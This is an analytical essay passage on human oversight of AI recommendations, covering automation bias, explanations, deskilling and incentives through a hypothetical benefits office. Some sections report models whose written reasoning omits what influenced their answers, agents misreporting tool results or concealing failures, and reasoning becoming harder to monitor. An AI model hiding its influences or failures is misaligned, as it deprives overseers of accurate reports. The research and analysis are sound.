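Reasons that are quick to check would also ease the office's problem of scale. If the reviewers caught 36 of the day's 48 errors, assessing those files in full would take 432 of their 1,440 minutes. The other 1,008 minutes would allow about 100 seconds for each of the 600 files. This assumes, optimistically, that a short check catches as many errors as a full one and never raises a false alarm. Even then, four reviewers could not cover the day's files if checking the displayed reasons took more than about 100 seconds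 per file.

### Explanations that persuade

Researchers in explainable AI build software that displays reasons along with its recommendations, often by highlighting the words or figures that most influenced the output. These explanations seemed to help in early experiments, where people who saw them made more accurate decisions than people working alone.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in those experiments. In every one they examined, the AI alone was more accurate than either the people alone or the two together. In one test on fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. An explanation would therefore have raised people's accuracy even if it only persuaded them to follow the AI.

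Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that they could separate persuasion from understanding. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Participants earned extra pay for correct answers.

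On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when the screen showed only the AI's confidence, and 88% when it also showed an explanation of the recommended answer. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This did not happen on the book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's mistakes unaided. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such clear mistakes taught people to rely on the AI less.

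They also tried showing the case for the runner-up answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with doubtful advice less often, as intended, but they still had to find the right answer, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

An organisation that tracks only accuracy could easily miss that persuasive explanations have made its reviewers worse at catching errors. Suppose the office has enough reviewers to check all 600 files, and that they catch 75% of errors and wrongly override 5% of correct recommendations. The supplier then adds persuasive explanations, and the two rates fall to 60% and 3%. Team accuracy rises from 93.4% to 94.0%, because correct recommendations are much more common than wrong ones. Yet the reviewers, whom the office employs to catch the model's errors, now miss 19 a day instead of 12.

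### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found that explanations did help people reject wrong advice under some conditions. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so it gave people no new reason to check.

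Their five experiments, with 731 participants, used mazes. A simulated AI suggested which exit could be reached from the start, and for some participants it also highlighted a path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path ran through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is fairly quick.

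In another experiment, people received the same path as a written list of steps, such as "left, left, up". They accepted wrong suggestions more often with the list than with the highlighting, and about as often as people who received no explanation. The list contained all the information needed to spot the errors, but using it was tedious. In a further experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more.

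A simplified version of the argument is that a person checks advice when

*pB* > *v*

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *B* is what catching the error is worth to them, and *v* is the cost of the check. If a model improves from 92% to 99% accuracy, *p* falls from 8% to 1%, so a check must become eight times cheaper to remain equally worthwhile. Explanations that were good enough for last year's model may therefore go unread with this year's.

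The maze experiments favored explanations in one respect, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw. The researchers designed them this way so that poor explanations would not distort the results. A real model can give a wrong answer with an explanation that looks sound.

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the experiments with beer and book reviews, proposed a principle in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that reconciles the conflicting results. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the recommendation. Highlighted words in a review show what the model relied on but not whether the review is positive, while a highlighted path lets someone confirm that the exit can be reached. Like finding that path, many problems in computer science are slow to solve but quick to check once someone supplies a solution.

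Fok and Weld tested the idea against 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. The same happened in three of the 24 results where the explanation did not allow verification, but in those three, showing only the AI's recommendation and confidence had also been enough to outperform either alone. The pattern is striking, though five successes are few, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published. A stricter test would classify the explanations before running the experiments.

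The principle also implies that some recommendations are easier to verify than others. If the model recommends refusal because a claimant's savings exceed the limit, one bank statement can confirm it. An approval is harder to verify because every condition has to hold, and a reviewer cannot check a condition if the document for it is missing. A false reason does not prove that the recommendation is wrong. Fok and Weld note that a bad path through a maze does not rule out a good one. Similarly, a claimant whose savings turn out to be below the limit may still be ineligible on other grounds.

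For some tasks, no explanation would let a reviewer verify the model's advice. Suppose the office buys a second model that scores claimants for their risk of future fraud, and the screen gives three house moves as the reason for a high score. The reviewer can confirm the moves, but no document in the file shows whether the claimant will commit fraud. Fok and Weld include predicting reoffending, a common task in this research, among the tasks where explanations do not make a recommendation verifiable.

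### What studies of language models add

Language models can explain any answer in fluent prose, which makes their explanations easy to believe. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) first had people think aloud while using a model, then tested the features that seemed to affect them. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. People given links to sources relied more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers.

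*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a study in which participants could not verify the model's answers. Some saw the model's reasoning, while others saw a summary of it or an explanation written afterwards. The reasoning and the explanations written afterwards made people accept answers more often, whether or not the answers were correct. Fok and Weld's principle predicts this result, since an explanation that nobody can check can affect the reader only by persuasion.

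People may not check a source even when they are given a link to it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A page number on the benefits office's screen will help only the reviewers who open the page, and it could make the others trust the advice more.

An interface can show where a model's output is uncertain instead of showing the reasons behind it. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents an interface that links claims to evidence, summarises recent laboratory studies in which such cues reduced overreliance and highlighted confidence helped people catch errors. But marking uncertainty on individual pieces of text often slowed people down without reliably helping them distinguish good advice from bad.

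Romeo and Conti's review covers professional settings more fully. It excluded conference papers such as Bansal and colleagues', so its evidence is largely separate from theirs. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable to users without making decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. In one study they reviewed, radiologists saw mammograms with heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark suspicious areas. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to lead to overdiagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

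According to the review, complex explanations added to people's mental load, while very simple ones left them especially prone to accept wrong advice. Offering several types of explanation did not significantly help people detect errors. Putting more effort into verification did help, which supports the prompts for reflection described in the section on bias.

A buyer therefore needs to distinguish useful explanations from convincing ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring "error verifiability", or how far a justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The benefits office could run a simple version of this test by giving reviewers a mix of correct recommendations and planted errors, with explanations for half of each. If reviewers who see explanations catch fewer errors and also wrongly override fewer correct recommendations, the explanations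 are mainly persuading them to accept what they are shown. The explanations are worth paying for if reviewers catch more errors and the rate of wrongful overrides stays the same.

### Why written reasoning is not a reliable record

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this text may not be a full record of how they reached the answer. Models produce it as they produce all their text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train models largely on whether their answers are right and whether people like them, and neither measure requires the written reasoning to mention everything that influenced the answer.

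The reasoning a model writes before its answer can change that answer, because the model works from what it has already written. But other influences can also affect the answer without appearing in the text. An explanation the user asks for afterwards is even weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the model writes it once the answer is settled.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, then examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, and planted hints are an artificial test, so we cannot infer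 from these rates how often a current model would omit something from its reasoning on a benefits claim. The results do show that a factor's absence from the written reasoning is poor evidence that it played no part. The problem may not shrink as models improve. In September 2026, a leading laboratory reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

How much this matters depends on what the operator uses the reasoning for. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness, the match between an explanation and the model's actual process, largely irrelevant to a single decision. A reviewer who reads in the written reasoning that the same £400 appears on two pages can check both pages without knowing what happened inside the model.

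Their argument is persuasive for questions that have a checkable answer, but weaker for choices between acceptable options. A model with the racial bias that Wilson and colleagues simulated in their hiring experiment could write that a candidate has six years of relevant experience, and a recruiter could confirm this. That would not show why the model ranked him above an equally experienced rival. Reviewers also need faithful explanations to predict where a model will fail. A reviewer who reads that the model relies on payslips, when it relies heavily on postcodes, will expect errors in the wrong files.

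### How agents add opacity

A model that recommends a decision produces one output to check, while an agent that handles a claim might fetch the documents, extract the income, look up the rules, query another program and draft the letter. Mitchell and colleagues write that a supervisor would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, its choice of tools, the inputs to each tool, its plans and the messages between components. The log is long, and some components that produced it may have changed or disappeared by the time anybody reads it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a certain tool, can be impossible to answer in practice.

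Suppose the benefits office's agent takes 20 steps per claim and a reviewer needs half a minute to check each step. Reading the log would take her ten minutes, nearly as long as assessing the claim herself. Like the written directions in the maze experiment, the log contains the information but barely makes checking easier. A short list of the facts behind the decision, each linked to its document, would help her more, and the office could keep the full log for investigations.

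The log may be wrong. Agents sometimes call a tool that does not exist, give a real one the wrong inputs or misreport what it returned. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Yin and colleagues, which found that work to improve models' reasoning makes these errors more common. They also cite evidence that some agents' reports conceal failures. Experienced developers nonetheless tend to treat an agent's plan as a good guide to what it will do. The benefits office should therefore take its record of each step directly from the tools where it can, rather than from the agent's summary.

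Errors are harder to trace when an AI system has several components working together. One may plan the work, another carry it out and a third evaluate the result. If the planner leaves out the fact that a claimant has a lodger, the system can wrongly refuse the claim even if the other two work perfectly. An inspector who examined any one component would find little wrong with it.

Memory adds another difficulty, because the same agent can behave differently from one month or team to the next. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that a large technology company gave to more than 20 of its teams. Each team's version had its own memory, its own access to documents and, if the team wished, its own instructions. In the group chat, the agent could not draw on its private conversations with individuals. These features are sensible, and the last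 protects privacy. But a colleague who sees only the group chat cannot reconstruct everything the agent has been told, and a test on one team's version may not predict how another's will behave.

In the benefits office, a caseworker might tell the agent in March to ignore a certain kind of payment, and that instruction might affect a claim in June. By September, when the claimant appeals, the agent's memory may have changed. Unless the office saved the model version, instructions and memory from June, nobody can rerun the case to see what affected the decision.

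### Whether the operator must understand the system

Some people hold that nobody can answer for a decision if they cannot examine the reasons for it. Answering for a decision means giving reasons and defending them against objections. A reviewer who accepts a model's unexplained recommendation to refuse a claim can say only that the model recommended it. She cannot tell the claimant what would have changed the outcome, and if the refusal proves wrong, she takes the blame for something she could not judge. In war, the inability to inspect a system's reasons also makes it harder to supervise an attack as it happens and to establish afterwards whether it was lawful.

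This argument's weak point is that "grounds" can mean either the facts and rules that justify refusing a claim or whatever happened inside the model to produce the recommendation. A reviewer who has established that a claimant's savings exceed the limit can fully defend the refusal without knowing how the model reached its recommendation. So the argument shows that someone must be able to examine the case, but that the model must be inspectable only where the case gives a person too little information to decide.

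The opposing view is that tested reliability is enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked, because experience had shown that it was effective. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues for this view using working animals, mainly combat dogs. Handlers can't see into a dog's mind, and a trained dog can still disobey. Armed forces still trust dogs with dangerous work because the handler knows how the dog behaves and senses when it may misbehave. Wood adds that we also trust colleagues without seeing into their minds.

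Under Wood's "humans-as-handlers" approach, people who work with an opaque system should see themselves as its handlers, like dog handlers, rather than its users. They would take part in the system's training, see which mistakes it makes and try to trick it into making more. They would then decide when it is safe to let it act, bear responsibility for what follows and help with repairs when something goes wrong. They would rely on their familiarity with the system, where people usually expect to rely on transparency. Wood thinks explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well, but warns that they could also create a false sense of security.

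This proposal demands much more than trusting a model because it passed the tests. The benefits office bought a finished model, and Wood argues that nobody can buy a trained dog and just expect it to obey. To meet his standard, the reviewers would have to see the training data, watch the model fail on difficult claims and have a say in how the supplier corrected it. Few buyers of commercial software get that kind of access.

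Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs breaks down in places. One faulty model can control many machines at once, so its mistakes spread in a way that a dog's cannot. A dog may err from fear, which passes, whereas a model's error may point to a flaw in its training data that will cause it again. Handlers can also grow too attached. Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot.

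The approach is weakest in its reliance on "gut feelings". Wood concedes in a footnote that trust born of familiarity does not always bring accurate prediction, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge. He offers no experiment showing that people familiar with an AI system predict its failures better than others do, and the evidence on complacency around reliable systems gives reason to doubt it. Handlers can also see when a dog is nervous, but a model can display a wrong refusal exactly as it displays a right one. Familiarity can develop into skill only if handlers regularly learn when the system was wrong. A benefits office would have to arrange this feedback, for example by planting known errors among the cases its staff review.

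A reliability test covers only the conditions in which someone ran it. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the result applies only to similar cases. Unlike a pill, whose chemistry stays the same, a model can change overnight when its supplier updates it, and new housing rules can make even an unchanged model wrong. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and that testing long sequences of actions costs more than most organisations can afford.

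One compromise is to give a system more independence as it proves reliable. In interviews with 17 users of the workplace agent, Qadri and colleagues found a sense that autonomy should be a privilege the agent gains progressively. The benefits office could let the model settle simple renewals first, then other claims as its record grows. The office would have to repeat the tests after every update, though, because the record only covers the version that produced it.

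A model's accuracy record can justify using it for a class of claims, but doesn't explain why a particular claim was refused. A claimant who hears that the model is right 92% of the time still doesn't know whether her case is one of the errors, or which document to dispute. Before the office sends a refusal, it can require a reviewer to write down the facts that justify it and the pages they came from. If the reviewer can't find any such facts, she has a reason to reject the recommendation, however well the model did in tests.

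## Skill loss, incentives and authority

A reviewer may approve a model's refusal even when she can find no facts to support it. She may no longer know the rules well enough to trust her own reading, her manager may reward her for finished files, or she may have learned that the office ignores her when she rejects the model's decisions. These problems of skill, incentives and authority make the four drivers worse. They also remain when the office replaces its model, because they lie with the staff and the organisation.

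A reviewer who has lost skill through lack of practice may take 15 minutes to do a proper check that once took her 12. A team of four such reviewers can then check 96 files a day, down from 120. She is also less able to judge the reasons on her screen, and she has better grounds for deferring to the model because she has become worse at the job.

### The ironies of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about people who supervise automatic industrial processes. She argued that designers often see the operator as slow and unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, and now also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People keep a skill by using it, but the machine now does the routine work that gave operators practice. When it fails, something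 unusual has probably happened, so the operator needs more skill than before and has had less practice.

People who supervise a very reliable system may therefore need more training than those who once did the work by hand. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated process have skills they learned doing the work by hand, and that their successors will lack those skills.

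Before the benefits office bought its model, each reviewer decided about 25 files a day from the documents alone. Those reviewers will often notice an odd recommendation. A reviewer who joined two years later has only approved or rejected the model's recommendations. The office may not discover this difference in skill until the housing rules change and the model is wrong about every lodger.

Even skilled operators can lose track of a process within a single shift. This tends to happen when they watch the process without acting on it, and it makes them slow to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 switched itself off over the Atlantic after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. The pilots had to fly by hand while working out what was wrong. They never recognised that the aircraft had stalled, and it hit the sea a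 little over four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Practice alone would not solve this problem, because even a well-practised pilot needs time to understand what the aircraft is doing.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that Bainbridge's irony applies to AI agents because "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who supervises an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations or doubt a claim. Supervision requires these habits, but they weaken with disuse. People who learn a task with an agent from the start may never form them.

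They add that training could make this worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. Tired supervisors approve quickly, and are more likely to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training favours more plans of that kind. Supervisors then have less reason to read closely, so the next round of feedback is worse. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers want careful approval but measure only whether users approve.

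The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues suggest it without testing it. Its strength depends on how much developers still learn from users' approvals. They note a shift towards training on feedback from other AI systems, which they see as a further loss of human correction. That shift would also weaken the loop, because a tired person's approval would have less influence on training.

Much of the evidence that supervising agents dulls people comes from self-reports. Developers have called the work stultifying or likened it to babysitting, and users say they hand over thinking they later need. These reports are good evidence that people are bored, but people are bad at judging whether they have lost ability. Mitchell and colleagues also cite what they call initial evidence, a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people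 were using AI to do a task, not supervising it, and the study doesn't show that they would later miss an error.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

Medicine has more direct measurements. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Software that marks suspicious spots on the screen can raise this rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the rate was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it.

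In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined how doctors who regularly use such software perform without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and, according to The Hospitalist, then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. The researchers retrospectively compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. The adenoma detection rate had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. In a statistical model that included patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the doctors' exposure to AI.

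The random assignment makes it unlikely that the result arose because doctors saved the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. But it does not account for any changes in the patients or the workload between the two periods. All four centres had also introduced the software, so there was no centre without it for comparison. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

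The fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre's detection rate tends to return towards its average after an unusually good few months.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Romańczyk speculated that overreliance was part of the reason (reported in Rogelberg, 2025). Another study found that endoscopists' eyes travel a shorter distance over the screen when the software is on. Doctors who get used to this might search less widely when it is off, but they could lose that habit sooner than they would regain a lost skill.

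In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how well doctors detect polyps after they stop using AI. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

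| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is consistent with a modest loss but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, though the comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from the AI while they had it, however, so they may never have come to rely on it. Among the less experienced doctors, two years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

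Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection rates held steady after AI was introduced. That study, too, cannot separate the effect of AI from that of years of learning.

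Sánchez classes the Polish finding as a signal, meaning a result from a single study or a weak design that needs further research. That seems right, since there is some evidence that people who regularly use AI do worse when they work without it, but very little that the loss lasts. Spotting a polyp is also quite different from knowing the housing rules, which a caseworker can look up but may not think to check.

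### Targets, forms and blame

A manager's target can recreate the problem of speed with any model. A reviewer at the benefits office works 360 minutes a day. If her manager expects 60 files a day, she has six minutes for each, half of what a proper check takes, even though the software would allow her a day per file.

Paperwork can discourage rejection even where there is time. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that some agencies require written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. Acceptance usually requires a click. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a recommendation has a probability *q* of being wrong. A correct decision is worth *B* to her, and the form costs her *c* in time and trouble. She gains *qB* − *c* on average by rejecting and (1 − *q*)*B* by accepting, so she rejects only when

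*q* > ½ + *c*/(2*B*)

Without the form, she rejects any recommendation she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If the burden of filling in the form matters half as much to her as making a correct decision, she needs to be 75% sure the recommendation is wrong before she rejects it. She will then approve a refusal she believes is probably mistaken, and the log will show that she agreed with it.

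Requiring people to justify overrides on a form has some merit, because their overrides are often bad. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and that they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A form also doesn't necessarily stop people from correcting the tool. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania requires written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff override the tool that scores reports of child neglect and abuse, yet an evaluation found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The evaluation did not test the effect of the form, so staff might have caught more errors without it.

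A target for rejections would be no better than a target for files. Some European guidance warns that if people agree with an algorithm too often, regulators should treat the decisions as fully automated. An office could satisfy that guidance by telling its reviewers to reject 6% of recommendations, but reviewers who chose the files at random would only make the team less accurate.

Blame also affects behaviour. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, a moral crumple zone protects the technology by shifting blame to the operator.

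One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had tolerated a recurring blockage to avoid shutting down the reactor, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to accounts that leave out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

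Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said that the technology had not failed. Yet by the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the chief and the suppliers had given every detective in the department an unreliable system, and disciplining one of them did not make it more reliable.

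Blame of this kind puts pressure on the reviewer rather than on the office's managers, who decide how many files arrive and how long each may take. If her name on the log protects them when a refusal turns out to be wrong, they have less reason to change the workload or the time limits. The pressure may not make her more careful, either. If she approves a bad recommendation, she can at least point to the model, but if she overrides a good one, the mistake is hers alone.

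### Whether a refusal changes anything

A reviewer may be allowed to reject a recommendation but lack the authority to change the outcome. Her supervisor may reinstate the recommendation, or the office may run the file through the same model again and get the same answer. If reviewers catch 75% of wrong recommendations but only 60% of their rejections stand, the office corrects 45% of the errors (0.75 × 0.6). Reviewers who see rejections overturned have a good reason to stop checking, so the catch rate will probably fall too.

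Giving people more authority to overrule a machine helps only if they can tell when to use it. The operators at Three Mile Island could override an automatic safety system, and they did so when it was responding correctly.

Laws often secure a reviewer's right to refuse an algorithm's recommendation but leave open what else oversight requires. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does, and an agency can technically comply with such a rule by having someone click "approve". Fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Meaningful input requires much more than a click, including reviewers who understand the system and have the competence and authority to overrule it, but none of the seven gives a standard for deciding whether a particular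 arrangement qualifies.

Green finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may change one, the court's reassurance doesn't hold.

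### Is the institution the real cause?

On an organisational view, the four drivers result from how institutions deploy AI. Managers at the benefits office chose to set a five-minute window, send 600 files to four people and buy a model whose supplier keeps its workings secret. They could reverse those choices, but a reviewer could not. On this view, training her to resist automation bias treats the person with the least control as the source of the problem.

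Green gives this view its strongest support by arguing that a reviewer's mere presence can do harm. Officials who would never let a flawed algorithm decide alone may accept it once a person has the final say. If that person can't catch its errors, the public gets the flawed algorithm and a false sense of security. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive, then answered critics by calling it only a second opinion. Green adds that even reviewers who corrected every mistake could be overseeing a system that no government should use, and would make it harder to argue for abolishing it.

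Green would instead require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify it in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The experiments would test members of the public and then the agency's own staff. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. In the benefits office, such a test would have shown before the purchase that 600 files need five times as much checking as the team can do.

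This view explains the office's windows, workloads and targets well, but not why the same failures appear in laboratories, where there is no employer. Nobody hurried the students in Shaw and Nave's first experiment or gave them hundreds of cases, but they still followed the chatbot's wrong answers about 80% of the time. Vicente and Matute's volunteers had no manager, yet they repeated an AI's mistakes after they no longer had its help. Green's own argument depends on such findings, because much of the evidence that people oversee algorithms badly comes from experiments with members of the public.

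A defender of the organisational view could reply that incentives also affect laboratory participants, who have little at stake and may want to finish. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, rewards and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that participants caught from 20% to 42%. Working conditions therefore make a large difference, but even with rewards and feedback, participants followed more than half of the wrong answers. An office that improves its targets and workload should still expect its reviewers to miss errors, and should not promise claimants otherwise.

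### Comparing the remedies

The easiest change is to make acceptance and rejection equally demanding. If both require a written reason, the extra effort *c* applies to both and cancels out, so the reviewer again rejects whatever she thinks is probably wrong. The form should ask for the supporting document, because a free-text box makes it easy to enter stock phrases or paste in the model's own explanation. At one minute per file, writing reasons for 600 decisions would take ten hours, more than 40% of the team's day. The office could limit the rule to refusals and stopped payments.

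Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. In the benefits office, a reviewer could decide three files a day from the documents alone, and the office could compare her decisions with the model's afterwards. This would take her 36 minutes, no longer than three proper checks. She should get some hard files and find out whether she was right, since practice on easy renewals would not prepare her for the cases the model gets wrong. A course on AI would not replace this practice, as in a trial Sánchez describes, a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

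The Polish study gives a reason for caution about relying on occasional unaided practice to maintain skill. The centres kept assigning endoscopists some colonoscopies to do without AI, and detection fell in those examinations. Either something other than lack of practice caused the decline, or unaided work scattered among assisted cases isn't enough to prevent it.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotation, which would give people longer periods without the AI. One of the four reviewers might work from the documents alone for a month, then swap with a colleague. The Norwegian results are consistent with performance recovering during such a period, although they do not show that it had declined in the first place. Rotation also relieves the monotony of approving recommendations and keeps several people able to run the office if the model fails. However, the reviewer working unaided can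 decide only about 30 files a day, so the others have to cover more of the model's output.

None of this helps a reviewer who expects trouble for rejecting an output. With a protected refusal, her rejection would stand until somebody else had opened the file, it would not count against her daily target, and nobody would penalise her for an honest mistake. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that organisations should reward careful review, and that nobody should oversee a system if they benefit from its output being approved. They have not tested either measure, and protecting refusals risks sheltering careless ones too. The office should therefore keep measuring wrongful overrides, but use the results to decide who needs help with which rules, not to decide pay or promotion.

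## How to find out which driver is at work

An organisation needs to know why its operators accept so many recommendations before it pays for a remedy. For example, giving reviewers more time achieves little if a supervisor reverses their rejections. If reviewers have only two minutes per file, protecting their rejections from reversal would not help much either.

How often people accept an AI's recommendations does not show why they accept them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. They may have been rushed, overloaded, too trusting or unable to judge the assessments, or they may have agreed because the assessments were good.

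Several causes can operate at once. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The screens made the classifications hard to assess, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Removing only one of these obstacles might have changed little.

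### Five checks, in order

| Check | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the window with the time a proper check takes | The check takes longer | Speed |
| Divide the checking time needed by the time available (utilisation) | The result is above 1 | Scale |
| Measure the catch rate and wrongful override rate with seeded errors | Reviewers with enough time still miss many errors | Bias, opacity or lost skill |
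| Ask reviewers to predict where the model will fail | They do no better than chance | Opacity |
| Trace what happened after past rejections | The outcome did not change | Lack of authority |

These two checks come first because they need only a stopwatch and a count of files, and because a shortage of time distorts the results of the later checks. The benefits office fails both checks and can act on that before checking whether anyone is biased.

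If reviewers have enough time and still approve seeded errors, the office should also test them on similar files without the model's recommendation. If they decide 70% of those files correctly but catch only 25% of the model's errors, seeing the recommendation has made them much worse, which points to bias. If they decide only 30% correctly, they probably lack skill or information.

The catch rate can also rise for a bad reason. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of a problem among much that is normal. The usual measure of how well someone separates the two is

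*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*h*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*)

where *h* is the catch rate, *f* is the wrongful override rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose the catch rate rises from 25% to 60%. If wrongful overrides stay at 2%, *d′* rises from 1.4 to 2.3, so the reviewers have become better at telling good advice from bad. If wrongful overrides rise from 2% to 13%, *d′* stays at 1.4. The reviewers are simply rejecting more of everything, and with a 92% accurate model their team accuracy falls from 92% to 85%.

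For the prediction check, the office could give each reviewer one-line summaries of 40 past files, ten of which the model got wrong, and ask her to pick the ten it most likely got wrong. A summary might read "renewal, part-time work, one lodger". It should not contain enough detail to decide the claim, because then a good caseworker could score well without knowing the model. Someone who guesses will find 2.5 of the ten errors on average, and five or more only about one time in 20. A reviewer who finds seven knows where the model fails. If she still approves seeded errors of the same kind, opacity is unlikely to be the main reason.

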